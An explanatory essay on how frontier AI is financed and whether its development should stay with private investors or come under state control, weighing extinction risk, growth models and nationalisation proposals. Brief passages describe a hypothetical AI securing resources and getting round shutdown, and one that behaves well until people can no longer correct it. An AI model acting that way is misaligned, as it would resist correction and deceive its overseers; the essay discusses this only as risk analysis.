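# Markets, state control and extinction risk in the development of advanced AI

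## Who builds frontier AI, who pays for it, and what state control could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At present these are large models that write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build them. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. People in the field call these companies laboratories, although they sell commercial products.

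Some of the people who run frontier AI laboratories say the technology could end humanity, but they keep building it, largely with investors' money. This has started an argument about who should be in charge of the work. The most drastic answer is nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its work to state ownership. There are many milder options, and their effects would depend on how the industry is funded now.

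### Where the money comes from

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and serving it to customers takes more. For years the money came mainly from the retained profits of large technology firms. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had told investors to expect for 2026 and got $720–740 billion. That total includes spending unrelated to AI, but AI data centres account for most of its growth. Google and Meta use some of the capacity for their own models, while Amazon and Microsoft rent much of theirs to customers, including AI laboratories.

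Capital spending by the same four firms and Oracle reached $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in. This was the first such shortfall in records that go back to 2011, according to *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). Payments to shareholders equalled 9.3 per cent of operating cash, down from 27.4 per cent a year earlier, and came from reserves, loans or new shares.

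Debt has grown accordingly. Amazon alone raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. Anthropic, which does not yet make a profit, had taken on $6.2 billion before its shares began trading, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Unlike shareholders, whose gains have no fixed limit, lenders earn a fixed rate of interest however well the borrower does, so they care mostly about whether it will survive to repay them.

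Laboratories without a rich parent company have relied mainly on venture capital, money that funds and companies invest in young private firms, hoping to sell their shares later at a much higher price. The Russian business daily Коммерсантъ reported in *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) that, according to the research firm CB Insights, venture investment worldwide reached $698.3 billion in nine months, of which OpenAI took $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion. Together, the two companies received about a third of the total. The National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) used a different count, by Crunchbase, of $679 billion, also a record for the period.

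Public share sales became another source of funding in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had delayed its plans. A listing lets ordinary savers buy shares and requires the company to publish a prospectus setting out its accounts and risks. It also gives the company a share price that moves every trading day. Legal experts told NPR, for *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), that this could cloud decisions that cost money, such as holding back a risky model.

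Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value Anthropic's shares lower because of this status.

### How AI might cause extinction

Extinction risk is the probability that an event kills all humans. "Existential risk" is a wider term that also covers a collapse from which the survivors could never recover.

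The route to extinction that researchers discuss most begins with how developers train AI systems. They adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will aim for in circumstances unlike its training. Suppose such a system comes to outdo people at planning, science and breaking into computers, and its aims differ somewhat from those its developers intended. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any aim, so the system would tend to secure them and to get round anyone who tried to shut it down. People might then die as a side effect, or because they stood in the way. Even if a system's aims matched its developers' intentions, a small group could use it to design a biological weapon, or great powers could go to war over the technology. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*,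 list loss of control, misuse and war as separate dangers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that Anthropic described the first two to prospective shareholders.

Opinions on the probability differ widely. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier development, and they regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds vastly superhuman AI soon. One Anthropic employee put the odds of extinction from AI above 10 per cent in September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Sceptics put the figure close to zero or decline to give one. Some doubt that present methods lead to systems that surpass people at everything. Others doubt that software would hold to an aim nobody gave it, or think that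 gaining power over the physical world would take factories and enough time for people to notice and step in. Because there are no past cases to count, all these estimates rest on judgements about arguments.

### Externalities, public goods and limited liability

Anyone who accepts a high estimate of extinction risk still has to explain why investors would pay to develop advanced AI. Three ordinary ideas from economics and law provide part of the explanation.

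An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people who have no part in the decision. A household with a wood stove gets the warmth while its neighbours get some of the smoke, so it burns more wood than it would if it had to compensate them. Extinction risk from AI can be seen as an externality because a laboratory's investors collect the profit from a more powerful model while everyone alive bears the risk. The comparison is imperfect, since extinction would kill the investors too. Externalities can also be beneficial. If scientists cure a disease with the help of AI, people who never paid for the AI benefit too.

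A public good benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. A street lamp lights the way for every passer-by, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay, and a street that depended on donations would probably stay dark. Research into keeping advanced AI under control is partly a public good, because a laboratory that publishes a good method has paid to develop it and its competitors can use it for free.

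Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose a woman owns $1,000 of shares in a ferry company. If a ferry sinks and the damages exceed the company's assets, the company goes bankrupt and she loses her $1,000, but the victims' families cannot claim her house. Without this rule, few strangers would pool their savings in large ventures. But it also means that she would lose the same $1,000 in an ordinary bankruptcy as in a disaster a thousand times larger than the company's assets.

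### Degrees of state involvement

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation begins with subsidies, purchases, shareholdings and vetoes, and seldom with a government seizing a company outright. By that definition, he thinks the nationalisation of AI is already under way. The main forms of nationalisation can be ordered from lightest to heaviest.

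**Regulation.** The state sets rules, but the owners keep the company, its profits and every choice the rules leave open. The state might require laboratories to report large training runs, check who their customers are, or obtain a licence before releasing a model, much as a drug company needs approval for a new medicine. How much the rules leave open varies widely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and a regulator that can refuse a licence can block a product. American rules for frontier AI are far less strict, and the experts NPR interviewed said society relies heavily on executives to judge the risks of their own products.

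**Procurement and emergency orders.** A government is also a large customer, and it can attach conditions to its purchases or stop buying. Anthropic resisted the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its talks with the Pentagon broke down in February 2026, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. In an emergency, the state can also act without bargaining, since the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a US president put government orders ahead of a firm's other business. In both cases, owners keep their property and profits but lose some freedom to choose whom they serve and for what purpose.

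**Minority shareholding.** The state buys or receives part of the company, while private owners keep the rest and the managers normally stay. The rights that come with the shares matter more than the size of the holding. Kalash favours non-voting shares held in a separate public fund, which would give citizens a portion of the profits without giving officials a say over the models. The government's "golden share" in US Steel, by contrast, carries a veto over some corporate decisions. US Steel is one of 41 companies in which Washington has taken a stake since January 2025, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

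In a **public-private partnership**, the state and a company divide the work. The state might supply land, electricity, chips and secrecy, while the company supplies staff and methods and a joint committee decides what they build. India has taken a step in this direction by offering public computing power to domestic developers. The state has a larger role in the American nuclear weapons laboratories, where the government owns the sites and pays contractors a fee to run them. The company keeps its employees and an income, but it shares control over the aims of the work and may have no right to sell the results.

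In **a single state project**, the government merges the leading laboratories, or their frontier teams, into one programme under its command. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something similar in a widely read 2024 essay. People often call the idea a Manhattan Project for AI, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Investors would leave with whatever compensation the law gave them. Private firms would still make the chips and put up the buildings, as they did for the bomb.

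"Soft nationalisation" means state influence through contracts, orders, licences or shareholdings, without full ownership. According to the analysis behind the phrase, the US government will use one such instrument after another as its worries about national security grow, and will take full ownership only as a last resort. Buying the companies outright would be enormously expensive. Google's and Meta's AI teams are hard to separate from the rest of their businesses, American politicians tend to credit competition for their country's lead, and a combination of lesser powers could give officials most of what they want. A government can also exert extensive control without ownership. In 2008 the US government took charge of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, and replaced their chief executives, while private shareholders kept their shares. The forecast is plausible, but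 it assumes there will be time for gradual steps, which a war or a serious accident might not allow.

State control could also mean a government acting for national security, which is a different aim from preventing extinction. Barnett and Scher compared a US national project with continued light regulation and rated the danger of losing control of AI as high under both. They thought the national project would be better at keeping dangerous systems from terrorists but more likely to lead to war or lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are the two researchers' own pessimistic judgements, but they make it harder to assume that more state control reduces every kind of risk.

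### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently, most of this was discussed mainly in essays. In March 2026, soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, told an industry audience that AI firms would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took white-collar jobs and snubbed the military. The news site Futurism reported that Musk publicly agreed with him. It also reported that Altman said a government project might have been the better way to build such systems, though he did not expect one.

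Talk of government shareholdings followed. *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) covered reports in June of discussions about a government holding in OpenAI. Altman reportedly suggested that OpenAI and other leading AI companies each give 5 per cent to a public fund (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026). In late November President Trump said that he had considered a stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips. Serving officials and chief executives were now discussing terms, though none of this amounts to a takeover, and a reported conversation is weak evidence of what a government will do.

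In the same season, Anthropic sold shares to the public, so anyone with a brokerage account could own part of the company. Its prospectus included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlighted.

### Four positions

Defenders of private capital want private companies to keep developing AI. They expect investors and competition to bring its benefits sooner, and think a company has every reason not to kill its own customers. Critics of that view want to end investors' control of the work, because they think nobody should profit from risking other people's lives. Opponents of nationalisation reply that officials face their own pressures, such as military rivalry and the next election, so a change of owner would replace one set of bad incentives with another. Advocates of liability would keep the laboratories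 private but make them pay for the harm they cause, carry insurance and allow outside audits.

Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about questions that evidence can inform. One is whether developers, who would die with everyone else, already have enough reason to be careful. Another is whether share and bond prices would reflect a real prospect of extinction. The laboratories have set up boards and trusts that can overrule investors, and have written rules for dangerous models, so a third question is whether these held when safety cost money. The case for state control also depends partly on how safely governments have managed the dangerous technologies they already had, including nuclear weapons and lethal germs.

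## The case for leaving development to private capital

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would take half the shares of the largest American AI firms as a one-off tax and place them in a public fund with voting rights and board seats. Days later President Trump said the government might take stakes of its own, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Defenders of private capital responded at once. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, wrote the fullest reply, an essay for the free-market R Street Institute that rejects any state ownership, including small shareholdings. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, also attacked the bill. The economist Tyler Cowen had already written in March on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2026), "I trust private companies with strong AI more than I trust the government". He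 said this held whichever administration was in power.

Cowen and Thierer oppose state ownership and command, but both accept some role for government. Cowen expects that a government with no say at all would "lunge" and seize the whole industry. He therefore wants lasting forms of official interference that do some good for safety and let officials feel they have some control, without giving them too much. Thierer accepts broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

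### Competition as a way of finding things out

Thierer's main argument goes back to the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), a 1968 lecture later published in English, Hayek argued that competing firms uncover facts that would otherwise stay hidden. He granted that competition would wastefully duplicate work if somebody already knew what people wanted and how best to make it, which nobody does. Within this argument, Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, distinguishes the claim that competition uses knowledge scattered among many people from the claim that it also produces knowledge nobody had before.

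The recent history of AI fits the second claim quite well. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but OpenAI, then a small organisation, bet most heavily on making such models very large. An official choosing one laboratory to fund that year would probably have picked a Google team. Thierer similarly notes that the public had never heard of some of the leading firms until a few years ago.

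A state can also try several methods at once. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium by several methods, and made plutonium too, because its leaders did not know which route would work. Thierer worries about what happens afterwards, when officials decide which firms and methods to keep supporting and the firms learn to please officials. He cites Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s. The board set routes and fares for American airlines, and Kahn found it so attached to the existing companies that he helped to abolish it.

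Nuclear power is a second example. An opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop, a security news site, blames the Atomic Energy Commission for putting weapons ahead of cheap electricity. The commission, which took over America's bomb plants and laboratories after the Second World War, did put weapons first. But the piece also claims that electricity could otherwise have become almost free, which is hard to believe because private utilities later built most American reactors and found them very expensive.

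### Who pays, and who stops paying

Investors have also supplied money on a scale that no legislature has matched. The four big technology firms planned roughly $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than three times the roughly $200 billion that the US federal government spends each year on research and development of every kind. The firms' planned spending for that one year is also about twice the combined cost of the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project at today's prices. Apollo cost about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, which is something like $300 billion today, depending on the index. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or $35 billion today.

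Public spending on AI is far smaller. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* reports that the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in 2026, up from an AI budget of $1.8 billion the year before. That is less than 2 per cent of what the four firms planned to spend.

The comparison is rough, because most of the companies' money goes on buildings and chips, many of which serve paying customers, and only some of it supports research. It also shows what legislatures have chosen to spend, which may be well below what they could spend. Dubach puts the whole US defence request for 2026 at $892.6 billion, so a government that regards AI as a matter of survival could afford to match the companies' spending. The argument also assumes that more money is better. Someone who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone could conclude from the same numbers that a poorer, slower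 state project would be safer.

A related argument is that private investors eventually stop funding a failing project because they lose their own money, whereas officials can keep it alive with other people's. Thierer mentions that the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. In November 2025 Sacks ruled out a government rescue for AI companies because, he said, America had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* reported his remarks alongside the journalist Shakeel Hashim's opposing view that a backstop follows naturally once politicians call the race with China existential.

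In *A tale of two AI capitalisms*, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that Sacks seemed to be preparing the ground for a bailout only 18 days after arguing against one. Investors have so far tolerated heavy losses. Lichtenberg cited internal OpenAI documents that projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and reported that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Such losses may turn out to be sensible investments in a large future business, so they do not prove that market discipline has failed. A more basic problem for extinction risk is that investors cut off projects that lose money, and a dangerous project might be profitable.

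### Political control and the race with China

Sacks's strongest objection to Sanders's bill was political. He told fellow conservatives that a "Central Government AI" should frighten them more than a central bank digital currency, because it would have more power over what people know and do. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, quotes his prediction that such a system could rewrite history, watch Americans on a large scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Thierer cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened television stations' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over jokes about the president. Thierer reasons that officials who can use licences this way could do more with shares in a company whose AI answers everybody's questions.

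This is a good argument for having several owners, though five companies are not many, and a company's owner can also bias what its model tells people. It applies more to existential risk than to extinction, because lasting tyranny would leave people alive but might prevent a better future, an outcome the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "world in chains". Barnett and Scher, who are not committed to markets, shared this worry about a US national project.

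Thierer argues that America leads China because its private firms compete, so copying a centralised system would lose that lead. But DeepSeek and Alibaba are companies too, so the contrast between the two countries is less stark than he suggests. Sacks warned in January that the United States could lose the race through too much pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). Fear of losing to China can also support government intervention. Aschenbrenner, who predicted a Manhattan Project for AI, thinks the government will step in partly because the laboratories guard their secrets so poorly that China could steal them. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please! that is sympathetic to fast growth, sets out his reasoning.

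An American lead would lower extinction risk only if the leader used the extra time to be careful, or if China would have been more reckless in the lead. Neither Thierer nor Sacks tries to show that either condition holds.

### What competition could do about extinction

Thierer hardly discusses extinction. He treats safety as one of the reasons people always give for taking control of a powerful technology. Sacks came closer to the subject in August 2025, when he declared that "doomer narratives were wrong". In those narratives, a single model suddenly improves itself and leaves every rival behind. He observed that the best models were instead scoring close together and that companies kept overtaking one another (Fortune, 2025). *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (Axios, 2025) quoted him as saying that this could change.

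Close scores are evidence that no developer was far ahead at the time, but they are weak evidence about later systems. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that its models might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. Close competition also would not help if several companies each lost control of their own systems.

A better case can start from Hayek. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI system that outdoes people at almost everything. Some researchers train models on written principles, others try to interpret the numbers inside them, and others use one model to monitor another. A single state project might settle on the wrong method and defend it for years. Several laboratories would be more likely to find the right one.

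Having several laboratories raises both the chance of finding a reliable method of control and the risk of extinction, as some invented figures show. Suppose each of five laboratories has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding such a method. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent, and the others can then copy it. Suppose each also has an independent 5 per cent chance of building a system that escapes and kills everyone. The risk from one laboratory would be 5 per cent, but the combined risk from five would be about 23 per cent. Finding a method depends mostly on the best laboratory, while avoiding extinction depends mostly on the worst. Real laboratories hire from the same pool and use similar techniques, so their chances would not be independent and both totals would be lower. Whether competition helps then depends largely on whether a good method appears, and spreads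 to the least careful laboratory, before anyone builds the dangerous system.

Rivals and customers can also expose faults. A company gains when buyers learn that a competitor's model misleads users or leaks data, and millions of users try things that no test team would think of. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the weaknesses they found. A secret government project would have fewer such critics. The benefit is greatest for products already on sale, though. Customers cannot inspect a model that a laboratory is using only for its own research, and the most dangerous systems may appear first among such models.

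### A model in which growth pays for protection

Third, private capital might reduce the danger by making everyone richer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models this idea mathematically. Philip Trammell is an economist, and his co-author is the same Aschenbrenner mentioned earlier, who now runs an investment fund. Cowen has promoted the paper since an early version, which he quoted in *Stagnation is the real risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2020).

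The model begins with a hazard rate, the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe given that none has happened yet. At a constant 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, with the chance falling towards zero over longer periods. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), where X is the hazard added up over all future time. Long-term survival is therefore possible only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

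Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. A growing civilisation passes through each level once, and if it grows through a dangerous level twice as fast, it runs half the risk because it spends half as long there. A civilisation that stops growing stays at the same hazard rate for ever, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard was perhaps lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

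So far there is no reason for the hazard to fall. The next step supplies one, by introducing a planner who decides how much consumption society should give up for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky methods. The hazard rate is now

hazard = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. If x is 0.9, society gives up a tenth of what it could consume. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous advanced technology is, and β how strongly sacrifices reduce the danger.

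Safety then depends on two conditions. The first is that β must be greater than α (and greater than 1, so that each further sacrifice adds less safety than the last). A society that held consumption constant and put all the gains from new technology into safety could then lower the hazard. If it could not, only giving up consumption altogether would prevent catastrophe.

The second condition concerns γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being when γ is 1, but less than the previous doubling when γ is above 1. Rich people then lose little by giving up some consumption and a great deal by dying. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

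Under these conditions the planner at first spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and every bit of consumption matters. The hazard rises as technology advances. Once people are wealthy enough, the planner starts to cut x, and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rose and then fell as countries grew richer.

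They also simulate an example in which year zero is 1949, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall around 2049. Humanity's chance of long-term survival from today is then about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these values to make the curve easy to see, so the results are illustrations and not forecasts. Still, the gain from speed is small, and someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI above 10 per cent would hardly accept a much faster and less careful programme in exchange for it.

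### How far the model applies to AI

The danger in the main model comes from having a technology. Nuclear weapons, for example, threaten people every year that they exist, so it makes sense to hurry towards a world that can contain them. Losing control of an advanced AI system looks more like the danger of an experiment, which arises when somebody first builds and runs the system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk and treat it separately.

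They include the speed of development, raised to a power ζ, in the hazard. If ζ is 1, two experiments are exactly as dangerous run at the same time as one after the other, so going faster leaves the total risk unchanged. Going faster raises the risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1. Once a planner is buying safety, this threshold rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation, so a brief acceleration lowers risk in many more cases. But this result assumes that one safety measure can cover any number of experiments at once. That is true of testing sewage for new germs but, as they point out, not of containment equipment, since each laboratory needs its own. And when all the risk comes from experiments, stopping completely is safest.

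The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may be high. However, a passage quoted on a business blog (2PM, *Strategy*, 2026) adds that if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, faster growth increases transition risk, and there can be a speed beyond which growth does more harm than good.

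The model also differs from the AI industry in that the 2024 result concerns speeding up all technology together, while investors are putting large sums into one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while protective tools improve on a fixed timetable, and the chance of survival falls from positive to zero. Defenders of private capital can plausibly answer that AI will also speed up vaccines and other protective research, but the outcome then depends on whether the protection arrives in time.

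Critics have attacked the assumption of a planner most. According to another researcher in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, objected that the 2020 version treated safety policy as though the whole world made one collective decision to maximise its well-being. Real governments compete, and none suffers all the harm from a global disaster. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 model made consumption the source of danger, when the worst risks probably come from technology. The 2024 version makes technology the source, which largely answers Thorstad's objection. Shulman's objection still applies, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

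The growth argument also depends on people still being in charge when they become rich enough to want more safety, and AI could take that control from them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an economy run by advanced AI and notes that the system might never take precautions if its values became fixed before anyone saw that growth was adding to the danger.

Some readers have taken Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model further than they do. Faster, Please! ended its account by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they offer no argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the safety in their model comes from growth bringing strict regulation sooner. They also do not compare private with public ownership. Their model favours private capital only if investors bring faster growth across the economy and somebody else then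 makes them pay for protection. Cowen wants something fairly close to this arrangement, which is far from leaving the matter to the market.

### Whether customers pay for safety

Critics reply that competition leads companies to find whatever customers will pay for. A bank buys an AI system because it is cheap and useful. A slightly lower chance of human extinction is a public good, so no single bank has much reason to pay extra for it. Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a similar case from the laboratories' history in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. The founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared what unrestrained companies would do with AI and promised to do better. In Schneier and Sanders's view, market incentives then turned both into corporate giants that protect future investor value.

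The reply is weaker than it seems, because customers pay for some of the qualities that matter for control. A bank that lets an AI system make payments wants it to follow instructions, keep within its permissions and report truthfully what it did. A laboratory whose model ignored limits in small ways would lose business and have a commercial reason to find out why the model did so. The founding of Anthropic also counts partly in the market's favour. Its founders left OpenAI and raised private money to work in their own way. Under a state monopoly, they could have resigned but would have had nowhere else to build AI systems.

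The reply is strongest for faults that customers cannot see. A system might behave well while people could still correct it, and misbehave once they no longer could. Until then, the bank would think it an excellent product, and the laboratory selling it would win customers from its rivals.

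## The case for taking development out of investors' hands

If customers cannot see a danger in an AI system, they cannot reward the laboratory that avoids it. At present, the laboratories' managers mostly decide how much danger to accept, and they answer to investors. The journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing that company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Critics of private capital think the people who decide how much risk to take should not be the ones who profit from it.

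### The argument for excluding investors

Their argument has four premises:

1. Investors gain when a laboratory develops and sells more powerful models sooner.
2. Careful testing and other safety work delay that income.
3. If an AI system kills everyone, nobody can compensate the dead.
4. People who profit from a deadly risk to others should not decide how large it is, if the others never agreed to it and nobody could make good the harm.

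The conclusion is that investors, and managers who answer to them, should not decide whether and when to build more dangerous systems.

Anthropic's accounts give some support to the first two premises. The company has committed about $895.4 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion falls due within a year, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). That is about $1.3 billion a week, which Anthropic owes whether or not a new model is ready, so longer testing costs the owners money.

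But the pressure to hurry is not overwhelming. A company can keep earning from its existing models while it delays a new one, and the share sale left Anthropic with about $232 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Closes First Trading Day at $97.17, 17% Above IPO Price* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. That would cover the coming year's computing bill three times over. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as safety required and not to bend to business pressure. Someone who accepts the fourth premise would answer that everyone else's survival should not depend on his keeping that promise.

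The third premise explains why extinction differs from ordinary commercial risks. If a delivery company's van injures a cyclist, a court can make the company pay, and that prospect encourages the company to train its drivers. After an extinction, there would be no court or claimant. A company could instead pay people in advance, and Senator Sanders's proposed public fund might work that way if it paid dividends. But accepting a dividend is different from agreeing to a risk of death, and citizens who relied on the dividend would have their own reason to want faster development.

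The fourth premise also applies to employees who own shares, though its supporters don't usually take it that far. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and at the price of the share sale their holdings were worth an average of $44 million each, according to HeadTopics. A reform that removed outside shareholders but let the staff keep their shares would leave the decision with people who gain from speed.

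The conclusion is also about who decides, which is separate from who owns the company. Airlines have shareholders, but a public regulator decides whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Someone could accept all four premises and ask only for a regulator with the power to forbid a training run. The case for state ownership needs a further premise, that outsiders cannot reliably judge or stop dangerous work in a laboratory they do not run.

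This extra premise has some force. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a model could cause a catastrophe during training, or while its developers are using it for their own research, before regulators have a product to examine. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work.) But inspectors could work inside the laboratories, as they do at nuclear power plants, so the case for ownership depends on how much they could understand of what they saw.

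### The proposals and their reasons

Several people have proposed, predicted or wished for a larger state role, but only Ian Hogarth rests the case mainly on extinction. In April 2023 Hogarth, a technology investor who soon afterwards became chair of the British government's AI taskforce, wrote in the Financial Times about "God-like AI", his term for a system that might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He imagined an "Island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where experts would do all the work on such systems. Governments would run it and outlaw every other attempt to build them. Companies could sell the results only after the experts had proved them safe, so investors could still profit at that stage. He thought the race between private laboratories would make the plan hard to carry out. The plan also requires a proof of safety that nobody knows how to produce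 even for today's models.

In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that as AI approached superhuman ability, Washington would bring the laboratories and the largest cloud computing companies into a consortium, which they would join voluntarily (Faster, Please!, *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*). His main reason was national security. The government, rather than investors, would control the work, but the companies could keep their shareholders, much as weapons manufacturers do, so investors could still profit.

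Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sets out a more detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). He proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western technology companies. Governments, companies and large institutional investors would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The US government would probably make the final decisions, but it would consult the others, and they could withdraw. If a pilot project went well, the partnership would gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to it. Belfield compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, though he admits that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

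His reasons are mainly legitimacy, security and safety. He thinks companies should not make decisions that affect all of humanity, and that competition, shareholders and limited cash push them to release systems quickly. But he expects companies to cooperate willingly only if they can profit, so his partnership would keep paying investors.

Belfield also ranks a private project, a US national project and the allied partnership from best to worst on seven qualities:

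| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are his own judgements, and he does not say how much each quality should count. If they all count equally, the private and national projects tie at 16 points, while the allied partnership gets 10 (lower is better). So even a researcher who puts companies last for safety does not clearly prefer a national takeover. He prefers the partnership, but considers it the hardest to achieve.

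Altman's remark in March 2026 about a government project was much vaguer and hardly a proposal, because he did not say who should own the project or why it would be better. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reported that he had wondered more than once about the government nationalising AI companies. According to Futurism, the technology journalist Casey Newton said on a podcast that Altman did not want this to happen, at least for now. The remark is interesting because it came from the head of a leading laboratory.

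The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic will ever earn enough to satisfy investors, because new models lose their value within months, the best ones perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. If the two companies fail commercially, they want the US government to take them over. Publicly run laboratories would develop the models with money from Congress, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities, charging regulated fees. Schneier and Sanders oppose generous payouts to executives and investors.

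Their reasons are democratic control and a fair share of the benefits. They reject AGI as a "fanciful and anti-social goal" and want public laboratories to make AI more useful to people instead. A laboratory that kept to this aim might avoid the most dangerous systems, so the plan could reduce extinction risk even though they propose it for other reasons. But the plan begins only when a company fails, so a company that made huge profits from an extremely dangerous model would stay in private hands.

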